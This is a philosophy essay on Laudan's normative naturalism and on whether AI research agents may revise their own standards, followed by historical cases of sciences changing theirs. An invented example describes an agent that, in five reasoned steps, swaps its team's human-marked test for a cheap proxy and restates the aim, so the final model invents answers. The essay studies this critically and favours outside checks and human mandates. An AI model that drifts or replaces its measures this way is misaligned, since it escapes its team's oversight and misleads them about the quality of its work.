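Sankey denies that the principle blocks the regress, because anyone can ask what justifies the principle. He defends it instead on the grounds that the main schools of thought about scientific method could all accept it, so two people who disagree about a rule can both appeal to it. He also argues that nobody could learn from experience without assuming something like it, because such learning means taking the past as a guide to the future. The sceptic wants a kind of justification that scientists never give and, on a naturalist view, don't need. Sankey concludes that the regress is always possible in the abstract but does no real damage to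 normative naturalism.

That is a fair reply to someone who doubts everything equally. It works less well for Laudan, because the track-record principle looks much like the fixed core that Worrall asked for. Sankey says that this principle is also open to revision, since induction might turn out to be unreliable, but it is hard to see how anyone would revise it. If proven methods began to fail, that would be a reason to distrust them in future only if past failures are a guide to future ones, and this assumption is the track-record principle itself.

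Cíntora finds another fixed point in Laudan's appeal to practical success. Laudan holds that the aims of science change, but he judges every period by its practical success, which makes prediction and control permanent aims. Laudan might say that it is unreasonable to demand a justification for such basic standards. Cíntora objects that Laudan himself blamed relativism on standards that nobody had justified.

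Logical consistency is a third candidate. *“Relativism, naturalism and reticulation” (1987) e os elementos desta análise* (Bassani, 2025) discusses a paper in which Laudan gives it as an example of a standard that rival camps can apply without ambiguity. So Laudan seems to have had a small core of fixed standards after all. That core would rule out a theory that contradicts itself and a method that has always failed, but it wouldn't tell a researcher whether to care about loss or accuracy.

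### Whether evidence can count against an aim

The track-record principle compares ways of reaching an aim and takes the aim as given. Laudan criticised aims for being unrealizable, and Siegel's objection applies to that. The criticism needs the extra premise that people shouldn't pursue what they can't reach, and no experiment establishes that premise.

Laudan could apply his own method to this extra premise by rewriting it as a conditional, "If you don't want to waste effort, drop unreachable aims." Evidence could bear on that, but the advice would apply only to people who care more about avoiding wasted effort than about the aim or what they achieve while pursuing it.

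Doppelt (1990), in *The Naturalist Conception of Methodological Standards in Science*, goes further and denies that every rule of method is advice about means. Some rules define what counts as evidence, proof or explanation in a scientific community. For example, a rule might say that a result is established only when a second laboratory has repeated it. To test whether this rule leads to more established results, someone would first have to know which results are established, and that depends on the rule itself. Doppelt thinks that scientists defend or challenge such standards by asking how well the standards cohere with a wider body of scientific judgements.

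In this example, Laudan could reply by asking whether drugs approved under the rule do patients more good than drugs approved without it, because patients' health doesn't depend on how anyone defines an established result. The reply is weaker when a standard has no practical effects to examine, as with a rule about what counts as a good explanation of the early universe.

Laudan had answered an earlier round of Doppelt's criticism in 1987. Bassani reports that Laudan claimed only that reason can settle some disputes about aims and methods, and that he strongly suspected scientists had made some changes without good reason. Doppelt called this moderate relativism, and Laudan wondered why it wasn't moderate rationalism. On Bassani's account, the two sides in a dispute must agree about theories, methods or aims before they can begin to resolve it.

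Dropping an unreachable aim can do harm, though Laudan also argued that it does none because people can't lose what they never had. Doctors who gave up the aim of eradicating all disease might miss cures they would have found by trying, even if a world without disease was never within reach.

### Freedman's defence and its price

Freedman, in *Laudan's Naturalistic Axiology*, argues that the objection confuses two meanings of "naturalism": rejecting knowledge that doesn't come from experience, and admitting facts but not values. Laudan is a naturalist in the first sense, so he is free to study scientists' values and use what he finds.

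One objection is that facts about what scientists do don't show what anyone ought to do. In her later paper, Freedman concedes that this inference is a fallacy but thinks the naturalist commits only a mild form of it, because the resulting norm binds only the communities that follow it. That makes the conclusion narrower, but it still doesn't follow from the facts. If the members of a field regularly drop unreachable aims, an outsider can still ask whether they should.

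Kuhn, whom Freedman quotes, offered a better argument. Scientists behave in certain ways that help their work flourish, so if nobody knows another way to get the same benefits, people who want to improve scientific knowledge should behave similarly. But this too is advice for people who already have an aim.

Freedman thinks a field could drop realizability, like any other norm. She even imagines a field that welcomes tension between its aims and methods as a sign of its members' diversity and sees no need to resolve it.

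Freedman's view leads to a kind of relativism. When two research traditions have conflicting norms, each can justify its choice by its own norms, and no neutral norm ranks them. Something other than good reasons then decides the outcome. Laudan designed his model to avoid this, but Freedman accepts it and considers it fairly harmless. On this view, people within a tradition share enough to tell good reasons from bad ones, and they can tell a colleague that what he thinks is rational isn't. They lack only a neutral ranking of the traditions, which a naturalist had no right to expect. The philosopher Jonathan Knowles thinks this relativism is pernicious.

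How harmless it is depends on who controls the norms. Freedman's reassurance works because the norms belong to a group, and one member can't change them by changing his mind. A researcher who could rewrite the norms whenever he fell short of them would never be irrational by his own standards.

### Three ways of staying fixed

Much of this argument turns on the word "fixed", which covers three different arrangements.

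Worrall wanted a permanent core, a set of principles that nobody may ever revise. The track-record principle comes close to being such a core.

A temporary hold is a part of the standard that researchers leave alone while they revise something else, though they may revise it later. Laudan's reticulated model works by temporary holds, and so does Kuhn's normal science, on a much larger scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that paradigms are immune to revision while normal science lasts, so a scientist who spends a whole career inside one may well mistake it for a permanent core.

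An outside fact, such as whether a patient is still alive after five years, stays the same whatever the researcher decides about standards. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher based his defence of scientific method on such facts. As Nola and Sankey explain, he assumed that people have to act on their beliefs, that they get feedback when they do, and that the world is arranged neither to suit nor to thwart them. He thought it implausible that methods could have so much practical success and still systematically mislead people.

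Worrall proposed a permanent core of standards to supply an objective viewpoint. But a core that everyone has always shared could still be wrong, and only an outside fact would expose the error. Laudan could point out that something stays fixed during each revision and gives a reason for the change. To call the whole series of revisions progress, he also needed outside facts, which he found in the track records of methods.

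An anchor can be a locked rule, which may be a bad rule, or an outside fact. An outside fact doesn't determine anyone's aims, and researchers can learn it only through some measure. It is easy to establish whether a patient is alive, but whether she has recovered depends partly on whether a lingering cough counts as illness.

### Five defensible steps

In Laudan's answer to Kuhn, a field changed its theory, then its methods, then its aims, and had a reason for each change. It can be a mistake to trust the end of such a sequence because each step was sound, as an invented case shows.

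A team wants a model that helps people with questions about long reports. Its test has 200 questions from users, each about a report of roughly a hundred pages, and people mark the answers. For 40 of the questions, the correct reply is that the answer isn't in the report. An agent runs the project for a year and makes five changes, one at a time, keeping everything else the same.

| Step | Change | Reason |
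|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program replaces the human markers | It agrees with them on 190 of 200 answers and takes minutes instead of a week |
| 2 | Keep only the 120 questions with short answers | Most of the program's errors were on long answers, and on these 120 it makes only one |
| 3 | Show the model two pages instead of the whole report | The twenty models tested so far come out in almost the same order, at far lower cost |
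| 4 | Drop the 40 questions whose answer isn't in the report | No two pages are the right ones to show, and scores swing with the agent's choice |
| 5 | Restate the aim as finding stated facts quickly | Every model the team has kept this year was good at that |

None of these reasons depends on which model ranks first. A reviewer who saw any one proposal would probably approve it. Even the last step passes Laudan's coherence test, since the team had accepted those models before anyone thought of restating the aim.

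By the end, though, the team is choosing models for how well they copy a phrase from two pages known to contain it. Suppose it now goes back to the original 200 questions and the human markers. The model it started with got 121 right. The latest model gets 104 and makes up answers to most of the 40 unanswerable questions. The change counts as drift because the team had a reason for each step but none for the overall move. Nobody ever argued that users had stopped needing help with long reports.

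Small revisions to a measure can add up to a large one. Suppose each new measure reverses the previous measure's verdict on 5 of every 100 pairs of models. After five changes, the latest measure could disagree with the original on as many as 25 pairs, or about 20 if the reversals fall at random. After twenty random changes, it would disagree on about 44, close to the 50 expected from tossing a coin. Someone who compared each measure only with the one before it would never see more than 5 reversals.

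At step 3, the agent compared the extract and report rankings of twenty models that nobody had chosen for their skill with two-page extracts. That check was sound for the models that existed at the time. Once the team started choosing models for that skill, the models improved on extracts but not on reports, and the two rankings diverged.

Temporary holds don't prevent cumulative drift, because the agent used them faithfully at every step and still drifted. A permanent core of rules about method wouldn't prevent it either, since the agent could obey "check each new measure against the old one" five times and finish in the same place. Making the original aim permanent would have stopped step 5 but not the four changes before it. It would also stop a team from dropping an aim that really was impossible.

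Laudan's requirement that new aims preserve much of the best past work might have helped, depending on when the team drew up its list of best work. If the list included an early model that users had liked, it would have ranked low under the new standard, and someone could have asked why. If the team had replaced the list each month with its latest winners, it would have gradually changed along with everything else.

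The best protection here is an outside check on whether users get correct answers about their reports. The team could keep the original questions where the agent can't change them, and have people mark a fresh set of answers after every few revisions, which would take a week each time. Users' needs change and old questions become outdated, so the team may have to replace the questions too, with some independent check on the replacements. For the same reason, a bad result wouldn't prove the agent wrong, but the agent would then have to justify the whole change from the first standard to the current one. In this case it could give good reasons based on cost, marking and the team's past choices, but none based on the people who read the reports.

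## Whether a machine has the standing of a scientific community

In Laudan's and Kuhn's accounts, a whole field changes its standards, and its members trained in different places and compete with one another. The agent that tested models on long reports made its five changes alone. It had a reason for each, as a field might, but nobody with a stake in the old test was there to object. The philosopher Philip Kitcher warns against treating a community of inquirers as a magnified individual. So even if a field can legitimately revise its own standards, it may not follow that one AI system, or a thousand copies of it, can do the same.

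### Rivals and copies

Scientists who share the same values can weigh them differently, as the two sixteenth-century astronomers did. They can also disagree about how a single value, such as accuracy, applies. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, gives the example of chemists arguing about combustion. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older theory, that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, could explain why metals are more alike than the ores they come from. Each theory was more accurate in one area, and a chemist could prefer either without breaking any rule.

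In a postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argued that such disagreement is useful. Einstein found an inconsistency in early quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected ordinary work to resolve it. Most anomalies are resolved that way, and most new theories are wrong, so a field whose members treated every anomaly as a crisis would stop making progress. But if nobody took the risk of pursuing a new theory, there would be few or no revolutions. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If every astronomer had judged theories by accuracy alone, nobody would have had a reason to revise it.

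Copies of one model may not spread the risk of backing a wrong theory at all. Given the same evidence and instructions, they will tend to back the same theory, and if it is wrong, none of them will be working on the alternative. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) proposes giving groups of agents different roles. Some would pursue long shots, using novel prompts and a high temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random), while others would act as cautious checkers. This would spread the risk across hypotheses, but if every group reported to the same evaluator, they would all still depend on one judgement of what counts as success.

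A community also supplies critics. The philosopher Helen Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* sets four conditions for effective criticism. There must be recognised places for criticism, the community must change its beliefs in response, critics must have public standards to appeal to, and members must have equal intellectual authority, so that consensus doesn't come from power or exclusion. Longino also lets the standards change, by reference to others "held temporarily constant", which is close to Laudan's procedure. But researchers can't decide in private whether their work meets the standards.

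A population of copies could meet the first three conditions by keeping transcripts, answering objections and writing down its standards. The fourth is harder, because the copies have equal authority but share a single point of view. Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* adds that assumptions shared by every member escape criticism even in a well-run community, and may grow stronger because they seem to have survived it. Her remedy is criticism from outside the community. She shows that human fields need it too, citing the racism and sexism in much nineteenth-century biology and anthropology.

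For AI systems, the obvious outside reviewers are other models. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. These reviewers would record their judgements before seeing anyone else's, because agents that exchange views quickly can amplify an early mistake.

How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer did so substantially more often, which is a reason to mix developers, but so did models that were individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, is more discouraging. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different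 providers as between judges from the same one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. Part of that overlap may come from the answer key, since the human markers sometimes disagreed and may have followed unwritten conventions.

Even a modest overlap in judges' mistakes matters. Suppose each of three judges approves one in ten bad changes of standard. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one bad change in a thousand. If half of each judge's mistakes come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all approve about one in twenty, and adding a hundred more judges with the same blind spot would barely lower that rate. Critics from other model families are worth having, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent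 judges.

Human rivals also have a motive to look for faults, because a measure that makes one laboratory look good may make another look bad. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) points out that AI systems currently stake no reputation on their claims, and that the scientific community can't sanction them as it can its members. This could change if, as *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) expects, future agents work among others with different owners, objectives and data sources. An agent whose owner had invested in the old measure might look hard for faults in the new one. It might do so even if the new measure was good, but human rivals do that too.

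### Grading one's own work

An agent that proposes a measure and then reports good results on it is judging its own work. It has seen which runs score well on the measure, and a model may also prefer its own output to better work by someone else.

One defence of an automated researcher is that human researchers also choose their measures, analyse their own data and decide what to emphasise. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi answers a similar defence of AI systems that recommend research topics. He says it overlooks scale, because automation standardises a fault and spreads it. A professor who favours flattering measures misleads her own group and perhaps her students, but a model with the same tendency may be used in thousands of laboratories, leaving few unaffected ones for comparison.

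Khosrowi also thinks that such faults are often easier to correct in machines than in people, at least in principle. For example, a team could give a fresh copy of the agent the aim and a list of possible measures, but none of the forty results, and ask it to choose a measure. A human scientist who has seen run 31 can't forget it. If the fresh copy also picks accuracy, the results can't have driven its choice, although it will still have any biases it acquired in training. An AI reviewer from another model family could mark the work instead, but it might need correcting for a bias towards machine-written work.

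Replacing a test is worse than grading results generously. A researcher who overpraises her results leaves the test in place, so someone else can use it to correct her. If an agent replaces the test and stops recording the old scores, later readers can't make that correction. The objection is much weaker if the agent has to keep reporting the old measure beside the new one.

### Whose aims they are

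Good reasons for a new standard don't give an agent the authority to adopt it, because the aim belongs to the people who commissioned the work. The same goes for human researchers. If a city hires a laboratory to measure lead in tap water, the laboratory can't decide to report on taste instead. A field like chemistry has more freedom because it sets many of its own aims, though the public pays for much of the work and has some say. An agent given a task by a team is more like the hired laboratory than like a field.

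Doing excellent work doesn't give a machine the standing of a scientific community. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, argue that AI systems can make scientific discoveries. One of their cases is a packing problem, in which a program must fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible without knowing what will arrive next. Researchers had a language model write rules for choosing a bin, and scored each rule by the number of bins it used. After about a million rounds, the system found a new rule that packs items tightly, but not so tightly that it leaves small, useless gaps.

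Duede and Friedman consider the objection that a discoverer needs social standing in science, which AI systems mostly lack. They reply that this barrier is a product of history and that there will soon be little reason to keep it. They may be right about credit for discoveries. But in the packing case, people had decided that fewer bins were better, and the program that counted the bins never changed. The system earned credit for the rule, but it did not set the goal of the search. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* leaves the question of what a search is for to the wider scientific community, if AI systems ever come to answer for their claims as scientists do.

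People can, however, hand over part of their authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf. That person creates the mandate by authorizing the agent, and can revoke it. Goals that an agent infers from the situation don't qualify. If the agent in the training run noticed that its team had always kept the most accurate model, it would have good evidence of what the team wants but no mandate to change the measure, so it would have to ask.

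A mandate can be narrow. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes authorizations that depend on a condition, expire after a set time, need approval from several people, or limit how far agents can pass them to other agents. The team might let its agent replace loss if the new measure better predicts users' ratings of models held out from the search. It could limit this permission to the next hundred runs, require two of its three members to agree, and forbid the agent to pass the permission to a helper. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, also recommends that people decide in advance which decisions they won't delegate at all, and revisit that list as the evidence changes.

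Strict limits may also discourage an agent from reporting problems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes the idea of an authority gradient from studies of human organisations, where a large gap in authority can stop less experienced workers from voicing concerns, and suggests that something similar may happen with AI. An agent that is not allowed to change a measure should still be free to report that the measure is bad.

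### Which ideas are worth pursuing

To take over the choice of research questions, a system would have to be able to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Khosrowi thinks nobody yet has a good way to tell whether a system can do this. Worth is hard to measure, so developers train their systems on things they can observe, such as citations, expert ratings, or whether two concepts that no paper has yet connected will appear together in a later one. But these also depend on funding, fame and personal connections. For example, a system may correctly predict that researchers will study a material for a certain property because two well-connected institutions work on that material and that property. That makes the study likely but gives no reason to do it. An idea also doesn't deserve attention just because nobody would otherwise pursue it.

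Expert ratings measure the worth of research more closely than citations do. In a study of SciMuse, a system that generates research ideas, 110 research group leaders rated how interesting they found 4,400 AI-generated ideas, and gave nearly a quarter of them four or five out of five. The developers then trained models to predict the ratings of new ideas. But the experts rated only proposals, and an interesting proposal can still fail to produce useful results.

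Predictions become harder to assess once people follow them. A system tested on old papers can't have influenced those papers. After its release, its predictions may come true because it identified a good idea, or because its recommendation led people to work on a mediocre one. Telling these apart requires an experiment to find out what researchers would have done without the system. An automated researcher is an extreme case, because it works on whatever it recommends.

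Khosrowi also reports a more encouraging test, in which a group at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how genes move between bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched a mechanism the group had confirmed in unpublished experiments. This is good evidence that the system can choose among hypotheses, but weaker evidence that it can choose questions, because the group had already decided this one was worth asking.

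Khosrowi objects to a division of labour in which people set the values and machines find the best way to pursue them, because people discover some of their values as research proceeds. For instance, work on machine learning raised problems of fairness and explainability, which changed what researchers wanted from it. A system's recommendations may also favour values that its users can't see, and people in a hurry to publish may not check for them. He also describes a stronger view, that a discovery is significant only if people played the right part in deciding that it is. On that view, no machine could take over the decision, however good its judgement. Khosrowi doesn't commit himself to this view, and his practical objections don't depend on it.

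### Computable curiosity

Mario Krenn, one of SciMuse's developers, is more hopeful. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) want to translate aims such as understanding, curiosity and interest into objectives that a computer can calculate and that apply equally to people and machines.

Programmers can already give an agent a version of curiosity by rewarding it for actions whose consequences it can't yet predict. Such agents have learned to play many computer games without using the score. But an agent with only this reward could collect it forever by tossing a coin, whereas a curious person would soon get bored.

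Surprise has two common formulas, which can give different results. Shannon's surprisal measures how improbable an observation was, while Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes someone's beliefs. If a coin is known to be fair, any particular sequence of twenty tosses has a probability of about one in a million and a surprisal of 20 bits. Its Bayesian surprise is zero because nobody has learned anything about the coin. Bayesian surprise seems closer to what a scientist cares about, but Krenn and Champion say that neither formula captures the emotion. They cite a study of more than two hundred scientists, which found that surprise often includes a sense of beauty.

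For understanding, they start from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. This idea helped Krenn's group design Theseus, a program that presents its solutions in quantum optics as simplified graphs. In one case the physicists saw at once why a solution worked and extended it to other problems. But this kind of recognition is hard to define in terms a computer can calculate. Krenn and Champion have recast the criterion as a test of teaching, which they admit they can't apply on a large scale.

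Another of Krenn's projects shows what people could lose if a formula replaced the ordinary idea of understanding. An AI system produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. After studying the designs for half a year, the researchers still didn't understand why they worked. They knew that something was missing because they still had the ordinary idea of understanding. If their field had redefined understanding as a score, and the designs had scored well, they would have had no grounds for saying that anything was missing.

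Judging whether an idea is interesting raises a similar problem. Krenn and Champion have ratings of more than four thousand ideas but can't explain what makes an idea interesting. A model could still learn to predict the ratings. If it then replaced the raters, it would keep applying the tastes one panel had at one time, even after scientists' interests changed.

A computable version of a standard does less harm while people keep checking it against the original. IBM's Chef Watson project scored recipes by their Bayesian surprise and by how pleasant they should taste. Chefs then ranked the results, so the formulas guided the search but weren't the final test of whether the food was good. When Krenn and Champion discuss automating the search for better rules of science, they themselves ask how to stop the rules from gaming the metric, and they expect people to keep setting the grand directions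 of research.

### Methods, proxies and aims

Delegation is easiest to justify for methods. In the packing problem, the system could try any rule because a bad one would use more bins and the system couldn't alter the count. An automated researcher can have similar freedom wherever a measure outside its control will expose its mistakes. The exception is a method that also determines what counts as evidence, such as the number of repeat runs a result needs, because relaxing it makes the researcher's other mistakes harder to find.

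The agent should have narrower authority to revise proxy measures of success. After forty runs, it may know more about the faults of its measure than anyone on the team, which is a good reason to let it propose a replacement. Whether it should also make the change depends on what the team can check the replacement against. Users' ratings of models held out from the search would be enough to justify giving the agent limited power to revise the measure. If the only check is the opinion of other models, which may share the agent's blind spots, the team should probably keep control of the decision.

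Evidence does less to support delegating aims. An agent can show that an aim is out of reach, or that the team keeps choosing against it, but somebody still has to want the new aim. People can let an agent pick a question within an area they have chosen, as Fujimura did, and ignore the paper if it turns out to be dull. If they let it decide what the research is for, they would have no agreed aim to appeal to when they disliked the results. Stating the aim at the start isn't enough either, because a team may realise only halfway through a project how much its users mind made-up answers. The agent therefore needs to keep checking with the team.

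## Historical cases in which sciences changed their standards

Laudan and his critics drew their examples from the history of science, where a field could change its standards if enough of its members agreed. This section covers six such changes, two of them unfinished. Four questions apply to each. What changed? What stayed fixed in the meantime? Did researchers have a reason for the change that didn't depend on the theory it favored? How could anyone tell later that it was an improvement? A change without an independent reason may be drift, even when a whole field makes it. The last question is the hardest because the people who answer it have usually been trained on the new standard.

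### Theories about things nobody could observe

Laudan's main example begins with the followers of Isaac Newton, who thought science should work from observations to general laws. Many of them applied the *vera causa* ("true cause") rule. Laudan (1993) explains in *Waves, Particles, Independent Tests and the Limits of Inductivism* that by the early nineteenth century this rule forbade scientists to give an unseen thing any property that ordinary bodies lack. Newton's theory of light satisfied the rule because it described light as particles that were too small to see but obeyed the same laws of motion as a cannonball.

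Other theories fit the existing standard less well. David Hartley, an English physician, explained sensation by tiny vibrations in the nerves. Georges-Louis Le Sage, in Geneva, explained gravity by streams of invisible particles, and Roger Boscovich built matter out of points that exert forces. Iranzo reports that critics objected, but all three men kept their theories. They needed a different standard, the method of hypothesis, under which scientists judge a theory by whether its consequences are true. The astronomer John Herschel and the philosopher William Whewell later defended this standard openly.

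The dispute became most intense over light. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that if light is a wave, something must be waving, and they called it the ether. It had to be weightless, unlike anything in ordinary experience. The physicist David Brewster complained that it was "invisible, intangible, imponderable". Supporters of the wave theory pointed to its predictions. Augustin Fresnel's version implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and it does. William Rowan Hamilton used the same theory to predict that certain crystals would spread a ray of light into a cone, and Humphrey Lloyd observed this within a year. By the late 1830s most scientists accepted that the wave theory was better.

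The wave theorists' reason for changing the standard was only partly independent of their theory. According to Laudan, they needed the method of hypothesis to justify the theory, and the theory's successes then did the most to win support for the method. This is close to circular, and Whewell promoted both. George Airy and Baden Powell took a middle position. They used the mathematics of waves but were reluctant to accept the ether, Powell because nobody had independently established that it existed. They still held to something like the old rule, but they could see that the mathematics worked. The two camps could therefore agree that the bright spot existed and that Fresnel's theory implied it, while disagreeing about whether such successes were enough to justify belief in the ether.

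Physicists have since dropped the ether, as Votsis notes in *Taking up Space*, so Brewster was right about that much. But they kept the method of hypothesis and went on to use it for atoms and electrons. If the new standard had been only a way to rescue the wave theory of light, physicists would probably have abandoned it along with the ether.

### Did that standard really change?

The philosopher Peter Achinstein thinks the standards didn't change. In *Particles and Waves* (1991), he argues that both camps reasoned by induction, and he reconstructs the wave theorists' case as a process of elimination. They assumed light was either a wave or a stream of particles. To explain how light bends at the edge of an object, the particle theorists had to suppose a force that didn't depend on the object's mass or shape, unlike any other known force acting at a distance.

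Suppose, using invented numbers, that the particle theory makes such a force 95% probable, while everything else known about forces makes it only 2% probable. The particle theory then can't be more than about 2% probable (0.02 divided by 0.95), which leaves nearly all the remaining probability to the wave theory. On this account, the predictions added support that the argument didn't need, and scientists didn't have to change any rule.

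Laudan replies that there were more than two options, since some people at the time thought light was a fluid, as they thought heat was. He adds that there were several wave theories, and Fresnel couldn't choose among them just by refuting the particle theory. His best point, made in a footnote, is that a weightless ether was as contrary to experience as a force that doesn't depend on mass, so the argument that refutes the particle theory should refute the wave theory too. He also asks why wave theorists emphasized their predictions so much if they thought predictions counted for so little. Laudan's account seems the better description of what the wave theorists said they were doing.

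Lugg (1984), in *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, questions the wider story and finds Laudan's periods too neat. The naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Maupertuis speculated boldly in the eighteenth century, when scientists supposedly rejected hypotheses. In the nineteenth century, when hypotheses were supposedly back in favour, Pasteur's work on fermentation and Koch's on anthrax were as narrowly empirical as anything before them. Laudan also relies mostly on what scientists wrote about method, and Lugg asks whether they worked that way or were repeating the ideology of the day.

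Callergard (1999), in *The hypothesis of ether and Reid's interpretation of Newton's first rule*, raises a similar doubt about Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who has a reputation for hostility to the ether. Callergard argues that Reid did not object to unobservable things as such, and that his objections to particular ether theories were scientific. If so, a leading defender of the old standard rejected those theories partly because he found the evidence unconvincing. The safest version of the case is therefore narrower than Laudan's. In optics, in the 1820s and 1830s, people argued openly about whether successful predictions could justify belief in something with no counterpart in experience, and most of them came to think they could.

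### Giving up certainty

Newton's admirers expected induction to produce laws that were, in Laudan's words, "true and virtually incorrigible" (*Thomas Reid and the Newtonian turn of British methodological thought*, 1981). Scientists now treat even their best laws as open to correction. This was a large change of aim, but it left most of the daily work unchanged, and astronomers went on observing and calculating much as before.

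The reason for the change was about as independent as a reason can be. Laudan raised the problem that nobody can check every case a law covers. This problem affects every theory, including whichever one is ahead, so no theory gained an advantage over its rivals when scientists admitted it.

It is less clear that this reason moved them. David Hume had made the logical point by 1739, yet Newton's followers went on hoping for certainty for generations. Laudan tied the decline of certainty to the return of hypotheses, since a theory about hidden things is obviously open to doubt. Lugg objects that the dates don't fit. Herschel and Whewell both championed hypotheses, but they also argued for forms of inductive inquiry they considered infallible. Laudan says belief in infallible science crumbled in the 1820s and 1830s, yet by his own account W. S. Jevons and Charles Peirce were the first to try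 systematically to base induction on probability, in the 1870s. Lugg asks what people were doing in the decades between. Perhaps no one ever decided to give up certainty, and the aim lapsed as older scientists died.

When scientists gave up certainty as a standard, they began to demand more in one respect, even though the change looks to a suspicious reader like an agent relaxing a target it has missed. Someone who claims certainty has no error to report. Once physicists admit that they are fallible, they can be asked to estimate how large their error is likely to be, and modern journals ask for that estimate.

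Later events also supported the change. Newton's mechanics was the best candidate yet for certain knowledge, and it had passed every test for over a century when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the theory predicted. The discrepancy was 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree, and explaining it required a new theory of gravity. Anyone who still thought that established laws could not be corrected would have had to explain the discrepancy away.

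### Gravity without a mechanism

Laudan argued on conceptual grounds that physicists had good reason to stop requiring that gravity be explained by contact between bodies. A determined Cartesian (a follower of Descartes) might not have accepted that argument. Measurements did more than conceptual arguments to bring the Cartesians and their opponents together.

Newton's theory implied that the Earth is flattened at the poles, but French surveys had suggested that it is slightly elongated. In 1736 Maupertuis led an expedition to Lapland, which found that a degree of latitude was longer there than in France, as a flattened Earth requires. Someone who found Newton's gravitational force unintelligible could still accept the result, because both sides already agreed that a theory of the heavens should get the shape of the Earth right.

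Newton's theory eventually prevailed, but it could also have failed by the shared standard, and for more than a year it seemed to have done so. In 1747 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that the theory accounted for only half of a slow rotation in the Moon's orbit, and he proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1749 he found that the fault was in his own approximation, and that the calculation, done properly, gave the observed figure with Newton's law unchanged.

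Kuhn pointed out that scientists who adopt a new paradigm usually lose some of the old one's successes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Kuhn loss". Descartes had imagined the planets carried round the Sun by a whirlpool of fine matter, which explained why they all go round in the same direction. Newton's law of gravity allows a planet to orbit either way. Physicists who adopted Newton's theory lost that explanation, and they had less reason to notice the loss because they had stopped asking for mechanisms.

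Le Sage still tried to supply the missing mechanism for gravity. He proposed that invisible particles fly in from every side, and that two nearby bodies shield each other from some of them, so the rest push the bodies together. To meet Descartes's standard, he had to break the Newtonians' rule against hypotheses. His theory failed, but his question was reasonable. In Einstein's theory of 1915, gravity no longer acts instantly across empty space, because changes in it travel at the speed of light. The eighteenth-century physicists were right to stop waiting for an account of how gravity gets from one body to another, but it would have been a mistake to rule that nobody should ever look for one.

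### How thermometers came to correct the senses

Checking a thermometer seems to require another thermometer. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, someone would have to plot its volume against the real temperature, which they couldn't know without a trusted thermometer. A good enough theory of heat might help, but physicists couldn't test such a theory without thermometers. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* (2023), the philosopher Hasok Chang recalls being completely stuck on this circular problem until he looked at how people had actually got out of it.

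People first judged temperature by their own sensations of hot and cold. Then somebody noticed that liquid in a glass tube rises when the day feels warmer and falls when it feels colder. Such a tube, with no numbers on it, is called a thermoscope. People's only reason to trust it was that it agreed with what they felt.

Scientists first trusted the thermoscope because its readings matched sensations of hot and cold, but they later found cases where the two conflicted. In a famous demonstration, someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold for a while, then puts both into lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives a single reading. Scientists decided to believe the instrument over sensation because the instrument was consistent.

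Putting a numbered scale on the tube required fixed points, and the boiling point of water, an obvious choice, turned out to vary. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes a committee that the Royal Society set up in 1776 because even the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Both air pressure and the way the water boiled contributed to the differences.

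Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan authority on thermometers, tried to produce true boiling by removing the air dissolved in water, which he did by shaking a flask of it for four weeks. The purified water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively, so purer water turned out to be a worse standard for the boiling point. Investigators eventually got a steadier reading by holding the thermometer in the steam above ordinary water at a set pressure, and by leaving in some of the impurities that De Luc had removed.

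Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed in the middle of the scale, even with both ends fixed. The lecture notes for NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a course on Chang's 2004 book of that name, reproduce a comparison of three such thermometers, all set to agree at 0 and 100.

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
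| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody could say which kind of thermometer was right, so the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different glass differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, but it showed that mercury thermometers could give different temperatures for the same oven depending on their glass, so their readings couldn't simply be the oven's temperature.

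Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Researchers start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to improve the standard. The NYU notes distinguish two results. In what Chang calls enrichment, researchers refine a standard without contradicting it, as when they put numbers on a thermoscope. In self-correction, they overturn part of what they started from, as happened with the three buckets.

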